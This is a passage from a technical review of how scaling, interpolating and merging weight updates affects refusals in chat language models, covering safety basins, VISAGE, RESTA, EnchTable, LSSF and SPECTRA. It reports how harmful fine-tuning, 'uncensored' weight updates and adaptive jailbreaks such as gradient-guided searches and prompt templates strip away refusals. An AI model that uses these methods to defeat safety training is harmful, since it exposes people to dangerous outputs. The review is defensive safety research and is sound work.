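Applying one update at many strengths tests proportional scaling directly. The weights are then θ₀ + λΔθ, where λ = 0 gives the starting model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and larger values go past it. If the update's effect on a safety measure is proportional to λ, a plot of the measure against λ is a straight line.

### Why fine-tuned models are usually connected

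Researchers first studied the line between two models by measuring loss. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) defines the barrier as the largest amount by which an interpolated model's loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses of the two end models. Unlike the older formula, this definition doesn't count a steady rise in loss as a barrier.

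Models trained from separate random starts usually have a high barrier between them, partly because the neurons in a hidden layer can swap places without changing the network's output. For example, a network that computes max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) might end one training run with weights (1, −1) and another with (−1, 1). Both versions compute |x|, but averaging their weights gives (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input.

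*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the random initial weights in an ordinary layer determine which neuron learns which feature. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint inherit the same assignment, so averaging their weights mostly combines neurons that do the same job. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) credits Frankle and colleagues (2020) with finding that sharing only an early part of training can be enough.

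Rearranging one model's weights to match the other's can also connect independently trained transformers. Theus and colleagues used this method to find lines with little or no barrier between pairs of Vision Transformers, which classify images, and between pairs of GPT-2 language models. For scale, a barrier of 1 in a language model would cut the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 2.7. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to larger models, including an image model that kept over 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the whole line.

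Fine-tuned chat models rarely need this rearrangement, and their weights also stay close to their starting values. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca moved its weights a distance of 3.14, while those of the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B were 1,821 away.

Still, a low loss on ordinary text doesn't show how refusals change along the line.

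### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues measured refusals directly in chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They took 20 steps along each line and counted refusals by keyword on 80 harmful prompts from AdvBench. On the line from the base Llama-2-7B to its chat version, attack success barely changed near the chat model. This surprised them, because a little fine-tuning can remove the same model's refusals.

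Peng and colleagues then moved all four chat models in random directions. They scaled the random change in each layer to the length of that layer's weights, so at α = 0.5 the change is half as long as the weights. Each model stayed about equally safe over some distance, then abruptly stopped refusing harmful prompts. They call the flat region a safety basin. They found the same shape with a second set of harmful prompts, and also when the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. The basin was wider in Llama-2-13B than in Llama-2-7B.

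Capability changed more gradually than safety. Llama-2's scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, showed no comparable drop along a random direction, and its algebra score was highest at α = 0.2. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

With 20 steps between α = −0.5 and 0.5, the weights move by 5% of their norm from one point to the next. The measurements therefore can't distinguish an abrupt drop in safety from a smooth decline over that distance.

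Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and plotted its training checkpoints along the line from the initial to the final weights. The model left the basin, and attack success reached 95.4% on the full set of 520 prompts. With 100 safe examples added to the training data, the model stayed in the basin and attack success was 0.2%. Any line from a safe model to an unsafe one has to leave the safe region somewhere, so the plot shows where safety changes but not why fine-tuning breaks it, although Peng and colleagues present it as an explanation.

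### What VISAGE predicted

Peng and colleagues turned the basin into a score called VISAGE, which is meant to measure the risk of fine-tuning a model before anyone does so:

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(α)], for α drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5.

ASR is the attack success rate in percent, and the average is over three random directions. A model with a higher score should stay safer after fine-tuning. This prediction was tested on two models.

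| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | 85.3 | 73.3 |
| Attack success before fine-tuning (%) | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| After 10 harmful examples (%) | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| After 50 harmful examples (%) | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| After 100 harmful examples (%) | 95.4 | 96.7 |

VISAGE ranked the two models correctly, but a random guess would do so half the time, and the models' attack success rates before fine-tuning give the same ranking. The difference that VISAGE predicted was also small, at most four percentage points, and both models had lost most of their refusals after fine-tuning on ten examples.

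Another problem with the formula is that it includes only points where attack success is below 100%, which leaves out completely broken models. Read literally, it gives a score of 100 whenever attack success jumps straight from 0% inside the basin to 100% outside, however narrow the basin is. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work.

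The score depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, as well as on the weights. Removing the default system prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that robustness to random noise can predict fine-tuning damage. They pretrained two small GPT-2 models with 127 million weights, one normally and one with random noise added to its weights at every step. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, loss on the original pretraining text rose by 0.55 in the ordinary model and 0.40 in the noise-trained one. However, the experiment measured forgetting of general text and could not test whether fine-tuning removes refusals, because these models had none.

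### How much of the step comes from counting

Chen and colleagues had models generate answers and scored each one as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe. With this scoring, they found basins for maths, coding and general knowledge as well as safety. When they instead scored Qwen2.5-7B by the likelihood it assigned to answers, the curve was smooth. They attribute the gradual capability curves of Peng and colleagues to likelihood scoring. If they are right, at least part of the contrast between safety and capability comes from the scoring method.

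*BUMP* reports the same shape for image classifiers, whose accuracy stayed nearly constant for a short distance in a random direction and then dropped sharply.

Counting each response as either a refusal or not can produce a step in the refusal rate even when the refusal margin changes linearly. Suppose the margin on every harmful prompt falls by 1 for each 0.1 moved along a line, the model always gives the more likely answer, and the starting margins are normally distributed with a mean of 4.

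| Distance moved, α | Mean margin | Attack success, similar prompts (standard deviation 0.5) | Attack success, varied prompts (standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 98% | 69% |

The mean margin falls at the same steady rate whether the prompts are similar or varied. With similar prompts, nearly all the refusals disappear between α = 0.3 and 0.5, while with varied prompts they disappear gradually. A sudden drop in refusals might therefore occur only because the benchmark's prompts are similar.

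But counting can't explain a collapse on both sides of the starting model. If a prompt's margin is positive at the start and changes linearly, it can reach zero in only one direction. For a model that initially refuses everything, attack success at α and at −α can therefore sum to at most 100%. Peng and colleagues found basins with two edges, and safety is completely lost beyond both, so the sum there is well above 100%. Unless attack success was miscounted, the margins must have changed nonlinearly somewhere before those edges.

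The count of successful attacks may be unreliable far from α = 0. Peng and colleagues show Llama-2's answers to a request for a tutorial on computer viruses at five points along one random line. The model refused at α = 0 and 0.25, and complied fluently at −0.25. At −0.5 and 0.5 it wrote nonsense, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal keywords. Between −0.25 and 0.25, the model stopped refusing this prompt on only one side, as it would if refusal depended on a linear margin. They report fluent text up to about |α| = 0.4, and the basin also appeared when Llama Guard judged the answers, so nonsense probably doesn't explain both edges of the basin in every model.

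Chen and colleagues argue that basins are not merely a product of thresholds, because inside a basin a model often changes the wording of its answer while the answer stays correct. But a threshold account predicts this too. Two phrasings of the correct answer can be almost equally likely, so a small change in the weights switches between them, while the correct answer remains much more likely than the wrong ones.

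Measuring the refusal margin for each prompt at every point on the line would settle the question. If the step comes only from counting responses as refusals or not, the margins will be roughly straight lines that cross zero at similar distances. If the network itself changes abruptly, the margins will stay flat and then fall sharply. Plotting the log-probabilities of refusing and of complying separately would also help, because the log-probability of complying rises when a model switches from refusal to compliance, but both fall when its output breaks down into nonsense.

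*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that a continuous measure can stand in for counted refusals. It uses the average loss per token on a refusal, which is lower when the refusal is more likely. Across four sets of prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the counted refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88% as this loss fell. The comparison varies the prompts but not the weights, so it doesn't test whether the two measures also agree along a line in weight space.

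### Flat in most directions, steep in a few

A model can be robust to large random changes and still lose its refusals after a tiny update. The random-update theorem discussed earlier explains why this happens in general, and the distances reported by Chen and colleagues are a concrete example.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to each of Qwen2.5-7B's weights moves the model a distance of about 251. That distance is spread over some 7 billion dimensions, so the model moves only about 0.003 along any single direction chosen in advance. A short fine-tuning run on harmful AdvBench data moved the weights by 0.071 in total, about 1/3,500 of the distance the noise moves them. Along the fine-tuning direction, however, this is 24 times as far as the noise moves them.

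Suppose a refusal margin starts at 4 and is exactly linear in the weights, with a slope of 80 per unit of distance in its steepest direction. The noise typically moves the weights 0.003 along that direction, which raises or lowers the margin by 80 × 0.003 = 0.24, and the model keeps refusing. An update of 0.071 in the direction of steepest decrease lowers the margin by 5.7, and the model stops refusing. A margin that barely changes under noise but falls steeply in another direction is therefore not evidence against the linear regime.

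Chen and colleagues nevertheless call their fine-tuning runs "within the basin" because the distances are below 251. But that radius was measured in random directions, and a fine-tuning update goes in one particular direction. They also argue that harmless fine-tuning should do less damage than noise because it is meant to improve the model. This argument is hard to reconcile with the loss of refusals after training on Alpaca.

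They do prove a bound that covers every direction, for a model with random noise added to its weights. If such a model gives safe answers with probability p before fine-tuning, its probability after an update of length s is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed probability has already fallen to 0.5 at s = 0.0038. At s = 0.071 it is practically zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all the fine-tuning runs they measured lie outside the guaranteed region.

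Next, they searched for the direction that did the most damage. Performance collapsed in every model and on every test, and was already at its worst at the smallest distance they tried. They call this a cliff, but without measurements at smaller distances, it could equally be a steep straight slope.

Chen and colleagues also followed three actual fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction towards the developer's own long-context version looked much like a random one. The Alpaca direction had a narrower and sharper basin. Safety collapsed quickly in the direction of ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data, while maths, coding and general knowledge held up. To compare these directions with random ones, they stretched each update to the length of the random perturbations. At α = 0.001, where safety under random noise was still perfect, the perturbation has a length of about 84,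 which is 27 times that of the Alpaca update. The curves therefore mostly cover points far beyond the fine-tuned model and provide little evidence about the line between the two models.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of direction in the weights of Llama-2-7B. The model stayed safe when its weights moved far along the alignment direction, which is the chat model's weights minus the base model's, but safety fell quickly along updates from harmful fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was 0.0006. Harmful fine-tuning therefore doesn't follow the line back to the base model, and measurements along one of these lines can't replace measurements along the other.

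Yang and colleagues warn that any move at right angles to the alignment direction risks a sharp loss of safety. But random directions are almost entirely at right angles to it, and Peng and colleagues found that small moves in random directions barely change safety. The sensitive directions must therefore be a small part of the space at right angles to the alignment direction.

### Past the safety-tuned model

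Most of the lines so far go from a safer model towards a less safe one. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) moved in the opposite direction, from an instruction-tuned model towards its safety-tuned version and then past it, up to λ = 1.5.

Jain and colleagues measured behaviour in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input names some operations and a string of symbols to apply them to. Certain combinations count as unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training teaches the model to answer these with a special null token. They compared three training methods. Supervised safety tuning trains on the desired answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and unlearning trains on the desired answers while lowering the probability of the bad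 ones.

For supervised safety tuning, going past λ = 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around refusals, with little loss of performance on safe inputs. Doing so brought no such benefit for DPO or unlearning, although those models still had room to improve. One type of jailbreak, for example, still succeeded 97.2% of the time against a DPO model.

In the layers that Jain and colleagues examined, the safety update acted strongly on the internal representations of unsafe inputs and hardly at all on those of safe ones. This helps explain why scaling up the update changed the model's responses to unsafe inputs but barely affected its responses to safe ones.

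They also interpolated between models that had gone through different kinds of safety training. Attack success fell gradually from the supervised model to the unlearning model, while accuracy on safe inputs held up.

The evidence on a real chat model is more limited. The internal representations of safe and unsafe prompts moved further apart as λ increased along the line from base Llama-2-7B to its chat version and beyond, but Jain and colleagues didn't report refusal rates along that line. The artificial refusals are also much simpler than real ones, since a single token replaces all the ways a chat model can decline.

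*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) turns the same idea into a general method called ExPO. It starts with a model θ₀ and a version θ₁ trained further on human preferences, and computes

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), with α > 0.

In the notation above, this is the model at λ = 1 + α. The method works only if some point past θ₁ on the line is better aligned than θ₁. This condition is much weaker than proportional scaling, because the improvement can slow down or reverse further along, as long as it hasn't stopped at θ₁. If training has already reached the best point on the line, there is nothing to gain, and the results of Jain and colleagues suggest that whether this happens depends on the training method.

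### Between the endpoints

Someone who has already fine-tuned a chat model can also move its weights part of the way back towards the original model's. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models with LoRA on reasoning, medical, coding and tool-use tasks. Each run made the model less safe. Interpolating back often brought attack success close to the original model's level while keeping or improving performance on the new task.

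Farn and colleagues describe the trade-off as smooth, whereas Peng and colleagues found a step in random directions. The two results are compatible because Farn and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data and moved the models much shorter distances in relevant directions. Their plots show attack success against task performance, with λ only marking points along the curve, so a smooth curve doesn't establish that either quantity changes in proportion to λ. They also chose λ separately for each model using validation data, so the method doesn't depend on a linear forecast.

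If a model partway between two others scores higher than both on a task, the score is not changing in proportion to the weights, since a straight line always has its highest value at an end. *BUMP* rearranges one image classifier's neurons to match another's and finds small peaks of this kind between the two. In the widest networks of the main experiment, accuracy one-tenth of the way from either end was 0.18 percentage points higher than at that end. Moving the same fraction of the way in a random direction gave no such gain. Safety could have similar peaks or dips, but these experiments tested only image classification.

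For safety, the worst point on the line matters more than the best. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) interpolated between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the share of base weights grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell and then levelled off at roughly 43–60%, near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat, at 60–62% for Qwen. The paper argues that any such mixture is at least as safe as the base model.

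That claim fits the measurements, but it doesn't follow from the safety of the endpoints. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) replaced blocks of a base model's weights with the corresponding blocks from its safety-trained version, and found that adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals of harmful prompts. The experiment changed one block at a time instead of following the straight line between the two models, so it doesn't prove that refusals also drop somewhere along that line.

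## Addition experiments: combining a safety update with other updates

Scaling a single update can't show whether the effects of two updates add. Measuring the interaction term requires scores from four models: the starting model, the model with each update alone, and the model with both. Most experiments that add safety updates have scored only two or three of these four.

### Task arithmetic on language models

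*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method behind most of these experiments. The method adds or subtracts task vectors, multiplies the result by a scale λ, and adds it to the starting weights. It sets λ by testing several values on held-out data.

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" first fine-tuned it on the most toxic comments in a dataset of online discussions, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting this update from the original model's weights lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Using a random vector of the same size instead changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, and fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the toxic share only to 1.8%.

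Adding the update raised toxicity by 52 percentage points, while subtracting it lowered toxicity by 4. We can learn little about the network from this difference, because toxicity started at 4.8% and could fall by at most 4.8 points. In log-odds, the changes are +3.3 and −1.8, which would fit a linear response if the subtraction used a scale of about 0.56. But the scale was chosen by trial, so the experiment didn't test a forecast.

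"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" gives weaker evidence for addition on text than on images. Image models with two updates added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on a single task. For text, the researchers searched 427 public checkpoints for updates that would improve four fine-tuned T5 models, and adding the best ones raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

Their "task analogies" are the closest to later safety methods. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, they took an update trained on Amazon sentiment and added the difference between an update trained on unlabelled Yelp text and one trained on unlabelled Amazon text. T5-base reached 93.0% accuracy with this method, compared with 92.3% for the Amazon sentiment model and 93.4% for a model trained on labelled Yelp data. A safety vector uses the same arithmetic. It is the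 difference between a safe and an unsafe version of one model, and it is added to another model.

Subtraction worked less well on a larger model, Llama-2-7B. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a toxicity update did not effectively reduce toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to a component that the toxicity update shares with updates from unrelated data, such as physics books and Roman novels, and reports better results from removing that component before subtracting. A shared component could cause this problem even in a perfectly linear network, because subtracting the update also subtracts any general skills it contains.

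*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) tests additivity directly, but between layers rather than between tasks. It edits layers 11 to 24 of GPT-2 medium to reduce toxicity, then compares the change in token probabilities from editing all these layers at once with the sum of the changes from editing each layer alone. It reports that the effects are additive, both for its own edit and for layers taken from a DPO-trained model. Since all the layers belong to one edit of one small model, the result doesn't show whether a safety update adds to an update from a different training run.

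### RESTA: adding refusals back

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) used addition to restore refusals that chat models had lost during fine-tuning. Their method, RESTA, has four steps.

1. Start with a safe chat model, θ₀. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat.
2. Fine-tune it on an ordinary task, which gives θ₀ + Δ. They used five datasets: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, code, and school maths.
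3. Separately, fine-tune θ₀ on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The safety vector is δ = θ₀ − θ_unsafe, where θ_unsafe is the resulting model.
4. Add half of the safety vector to the model from step 2, which gives θ₀ + Δ + 0.5δ.

A safety vector computed as the chat model minus its base model would also contain changes related to helpfulness, because chat training teaches both.

Adding the safety vector reduced the share of unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after parameter-efficient fine-tuning (LoRA) and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning, averaged over three existing sets of harmful questions. The 5.1% figure also reflects a pruning step called DARE, which sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning update's entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Plain addition gives 6.2%. For full fine-tuning, the individual results average 10.9% before plain addition and 2.0%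 after, which is somewhat higher than 9.2% and 1.5% but a similar proportional drop. Adding the safety vector also lowered task scores by a relative 2.4% or so after LoRA and about 0.5% after full fine-tuning.

Bhardwaj and colleagues motivate the method by writing the fine-tuning update as an ideal task update minus some multiple of δ, so that adding δ cancels the damage. They don't measure how much of the update lies along δ. The method's success doesn't settle this, because any vector that raises the refusal margin on harmful prompts could restore refusals, even if fine-tuning had not moved the model in the opposite direction.

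They also don't score the chat model with only the safety vector added, so we can't calculate the interaction term exactly, but their other scores put an upper limit on it. On CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that they wrote, the chat model gave unsafe answers 2.2% of the time. LoRA fine-tuning raised the rate to 33.6%, and adding the safety vector to the fine-tuned model lowered it to 13.2%. A rate can't fall below zero, so the safety vector alone could lower the chat model's rate by at most 2.2 points. If the effects were additive, the vector would also lower the fine-tuned model's rate by at most 2.2 points, to 31.4%. The actual rate was 13.2%, so the interaction term is −18.2 points or lower.

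Much or all of this interaction could come from measuring safety by counting unsafe answers. The vector lowered the log-odds of the fine-tuned models' average unsafe rate by 1.2. The same change would take the chat model from 2.2% to 0.7%, or from 12 unsafe answers to about 4. The effects could therefore be additive in log-odds but far from additive in the rate. Refusal margins would be a better way to check this because the counts are so small.

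### What later methods had to correct

In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested plain RESTA on a wider range of models and compared it with their own method, EnchTable. The models were publicly available specialist models, except for one that they fine-tuned with LoRA. The table shows results for the version of EnchTable that changes only the attention layers.

| Fine-tuned model | Unsafe answers: before | RESTA | EnchTable | Task score: before | RESTA | EnchTable |
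|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3, maths | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3, medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.3% | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 32.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 68.3 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
| Mistral, code | 64.8% | 64.5% | 15.0% | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3, code, LoRA | 27.3% | 27.6% | 5.1% | 60.1 | 60.1 | 59.5 |

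RESTA failed on three of these models, apparently for two different reasons. On Mistral and the LoRA model, it changed neither the unsafe rate nor the coding score, which suggests that the safety vector was too small to have an effect. A larger scale might have fixed that.

RESTA made the medical model much less safe overall. It lowered the unsafe rate on one set of harmful questions from 22.3% to 10.8%, but raised it on another from 11.8% to 42.5%, so whether the vector helped or hurt depended on the prompts. (The four sets behind the 8.3% in the table actually average 10.9%, which is still far below 23.3%.) One possible cause is that the safety vector comes from a separate aligned model, while the specialists may have started from the unaligned base model, and a vector that improves safety at one set of weights may not do so at another.

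EnchTable corrects both the safety vector and its size. It trains the unsafe model in the linearised network, which reduced interference between image tasks in experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. It then scales the vector to a tenth of the fine-tuning update's length and shrinks it further in layers where the main directions of the two overlap.

Wu and colleagues also tried each correction alone on the Llama-3 code model. Scaling an ordinary safety vector lowered the unsafe rate from 80.2% to 63.7%. The linearised vector without scaling gave 80.6% and didn't change the coding scores. Both corrections together gave 2.9%. They describe scaling as protection against a safety vector that is too large, but the unchanged coding scores suggest that scaling here enlarged a very small vector. Plain RESTA had reached 2.0% on this model, so the comparison can't explain why RESTA failed on the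 medical model.

Their tests of different safety vector lengths show a clearer departure from linearity. The unsafe rate fell until the vector was about 12% as long as the fine-tuning update, then rose as the vector got longer.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, found a different problem with plain addition. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. RESTA lowered its accuracy from 63% to 25% and raised refusals on AdvBench's harmful prompts only from 4% to 33%. RESTA worked much better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lowering accuracy by 5 points and raising refusals from 20% to 94%.

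LSSF keeps only part of the safety vector. It runs the safe model on 128 harmful queries with refusals, finds the main directions in each layer's outputs, and projects the safety vector onto them, with extra weight for the strongest directions. On the Llama model, this gave 64% accuracy and 100% refusals. The discarded part of the vector probably caused most of the accuracy loss, but this doesn't show that additivity failed. If the full vector also lowered the original chat model's accuracy by 38 points, the two effects would add perfectly. The improvement in refusals is also hard to interpret because LSSF both removes some directions and reweights the rest.

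Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, don't use a safety vector at all. Their method, SPECTRA, finds a refusal direction r in the original chat model by subtracting its average internal activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. It then changes a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

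W′ = W + αrrᵀΠW,

where α is the strength of the edit and Π projects onto the main directions in the layer's output on harmful prompts. If the layer's output was h, it becomes h + α(rᵀΠh)r. The edit therefore adds more of the refusal direction when the layer's output already resembles its output on harmful prompts.

Chhabra and colleagues calculated the edit from each model's fine-tuned weights instead of adding the same vector to every model. They also chose α and the number of directions in Π separately for each model. The edit reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 6% in a medical version of Llama-2 and from 66% to 1% in a financial version of Gemma-2, but only from 66% to 43% in a legal version of Llama-2.

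Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. In the medical model, the edited layer added about a quarter less along the refusal direction than the same layer in the original model. This happened because earlier layers had changed, which altered the layer's inputs. Changes to the layer's own weights contributed almost nothing to the loss. The effect of editing one layer can therefore depend on updates to others, which is one way additivity can fail.

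RESTA, EnchTable, LSSF and SPECTRA all show that a repaired model can be safer than the fine-tuned model it came from, but none of them measures the interaction term between the safety edit and the fine-tuning update. The grid of scales in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, described earlier, is suitable for measuring it because the grid includes each update alone.

### Merging skills into a model that already refuses

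People more often merge models to add skills. They take a chat model that refuses harmful requests and add updates from models specialised in maths, code or medicine. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three chat models, two updates, four merging methods and five scales. One update came from maths training and the other from an "uncensored" model whose makers had removed its refusals. An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models both rated it harmful.

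The maths update did not reduce refusals in the two safer chat models. Attack success started at 20% in Qwen2.5-7B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B, and fell as low as 9% and 7% after merging. Ma and colleagues attribute most of this apparent improvement to errors in scoring requests for copyrighted text. The uncensored update raised attack success to 61% and 54%. In Mistral-7B, attack success started at 48% and rose with either update. The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 points of one another, so the choice of update and chat model mattered much more than the merging method.

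Harmless updates aren't always this safe to merge. Merging an update trained on Alpaca data raised attack success in Qwen from 20% to 28%, which fits the earlier evidence that ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals.

The uncensored update gives a rough test of proportional scaling. On a subset of 50 prompts, one can interpolate linearly between the attack success rates of the chat model and the full-strength merge to predict the rates at intermediate strengths.

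| Chat model | Scale 0 | Scale 0.2 (predicted) | Scale 0.6 (predicted) | Scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 30% (32%) | 52% (49%) | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 24% (24%) | 30% (33%) | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 52% (54%) | 58% (61%) | 68% |

Every prediction is within two prompts of the measured result. A linear forecast worked here even for a counted rate, probably because the prompts vary widely in how firmly the model refuses them. But each merge adds only one update to a chat model, so none tests whether two updates add.

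### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The figures so far come from static tests, which use a fixed list of harmful prompts. An adaptive attack instead searches for wording that gets a particular model to comply. Merged models that look equally safe on the static test can differ greatly under attack. With the maths update at scale 0.6, the static compliance rate on the 50-prompt subset was 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. A search guided by the model's gradients raised these rates to 28% and 12%. Trying several publicly known prompt templates succeeded more often: 66–76% of the time on Qwen's maths merges and 22–24% on Llama's.

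Merging didn't cause this weakness. The original Qwen model went from 24% to 48% under the gradient-based attack, so it was more vulnerable than its maths merges. A merged Gemma-2-9B complied with 2% of the static prompts but 60% of those in templates, and before merging the model already complied with 64% of the prompts in templates.

Refusal margins may explain this. Suppose one model refuses a prompt with a margin of 1 and another with a margin of 6. Both pass a static test, but an attack that lowers the margin by 3 succeeds only on the first model. If an update lowers both margins by 0.5, the static refusal rate doesn't change, although the first model has lost half its margin. A correct forecast of the static rate could therefore miss a loss of robustness. Ma and colleagues measured success rates rather than margins, so their results don't test this explanation.

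### Forecasting the damage from a merge

Ma and colleagues tried to predict the damage from the updates alone. For each chat model, they subtracted the weights of a version with refusals removed from the original weights, took the main directions of the difference, and calculated what share of an update's squared length lay along them. The share was 99% for the uncensored update, largely because the directions came from the same kind of refusal removal. It was about 0.1% for the maths and code updates.

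A low share didn't guarantee safety. A model that had lost its refusals through ordinary training also had a share of 0.1%, but merging it into Qwen raised static attack success from 20% to 47%. In a chat model left out of the fit, this share and related features predicted the size of the loss under adaptive attack no better than chance.

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, derives a formula for merging damage. For two updates added at full strength, the loss on the first task rises above that of the model fine-tuned only on that task by about

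½Δ₂ᵀH₁Δ₂,

where H₁ is the Hessian of the first task's loss at the weights fine-tuned on that task. The full bound adds a term for any gradient left after fine-tuning and one that grows with the cube of the distance moved. The formula describes all the damage that the second update does once the first is in place, including damage it would have done alone. The interaction term would be only the difference between the two.

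In a 15-weight classifier, where Moayedikia could calculate everything exactly, the formula's median error was 2.9% with the second update at a tenth of its strength, 22% at full strength and 38% at double strength. The formula did much worse on BERT, a text model with about 110 million weights, for which Moayedikia had to replace the Hessian with statistics from the optimiser. The predicted damage had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the actual damage, lower than the 0.39 for the squared distance the weights moved during merging. In 73 of 240 cases, merging lowered the loss, which the formula can't predict when the estimated curvature is never negative. The experiments tested ordinary language tasks, not refusals.

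The starting model's knowledge may better predict whether an update survives merging. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, trained LoRA adapters that each corrected one factual error in Llama-3.2-3B, kept the 639 that worked, and merged them in random groups. A correction was more likely to survive if the original model had already given the right answer almost as much probability as its most probable wrong answer. The size of the update correlated only weakly with survival (about 0.1). This fits the theory of Malladi and colleagues, in which a task that the model nearly solves requires only a small change. By the same reasoning, a safety update might survive merging better in a model that already almost refuses, but Rahamim and colleagues didn't test refusals.

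Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, want to forecast the result after only the first 10% of an adapter's training. Their predictor, MergeProbe, compares adapters' updates, gradients and internal activations. Its target is based on retention, the share of an adapter's improvement that survives merging:

retention = (score after merging − starting score) / (score with the adapter alone − starting score).

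Retention can fall below 100% even when two updates don't interact. Suppose a safety adapter alone raises refusals from 50% to 90%, a maths adapter alone lowers them from 50% to 40%, and both together give 80%. Retention is 75%, because 30 points of the safety adapter's 40-point gain remain. But the effects add exactly, since the 10 points lost are the maths adapter's own effect.

Tang and colleagues report that MergeProbe retains 88.7% of the safety adapter's improvement, compared with 58.3% for simple averaging. These numbers come from small pilot runs and a simulator built so that early measurements become more informative as training proceeds. The results therefore cannot show whether early training predicts the loss of refusals in real models. They suggest that it does because LoRA training settles the direction of an update early and afterwards mostly changes its length, and this idea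 is still worth testing. If so, an early checkpoint would reveal which updates conflict, but predicting how much damage they do would also require knowing their final lengths.

### Refusals have no domain of their own

Weight disentanglement, the main theoretical condition for task arithmetic, assumes that different tasks have separate inputs. Wu and colleagues name it as one of the two properties EnchTable relies on.

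Treating each task's inputs as separate makes sense for photos of cars and satellite images, but harmful requests can concern medicine, law or code, and can be in any language. A harmful medical question is both a medical input and a safety input. Disentanglement would require the combined model to answer it as the model with only the medical update would, and also as the model with only the safety update would. If one of those models complies and the other refuses, the combined model can't match both.

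One could instead assign all harmful questions to safety and only harmless ones to medicine. The inputs would then no longer overlap. But if disentanglement held, medical fine-tuning would leave refusals intact, and RESTA would be unnecessary.

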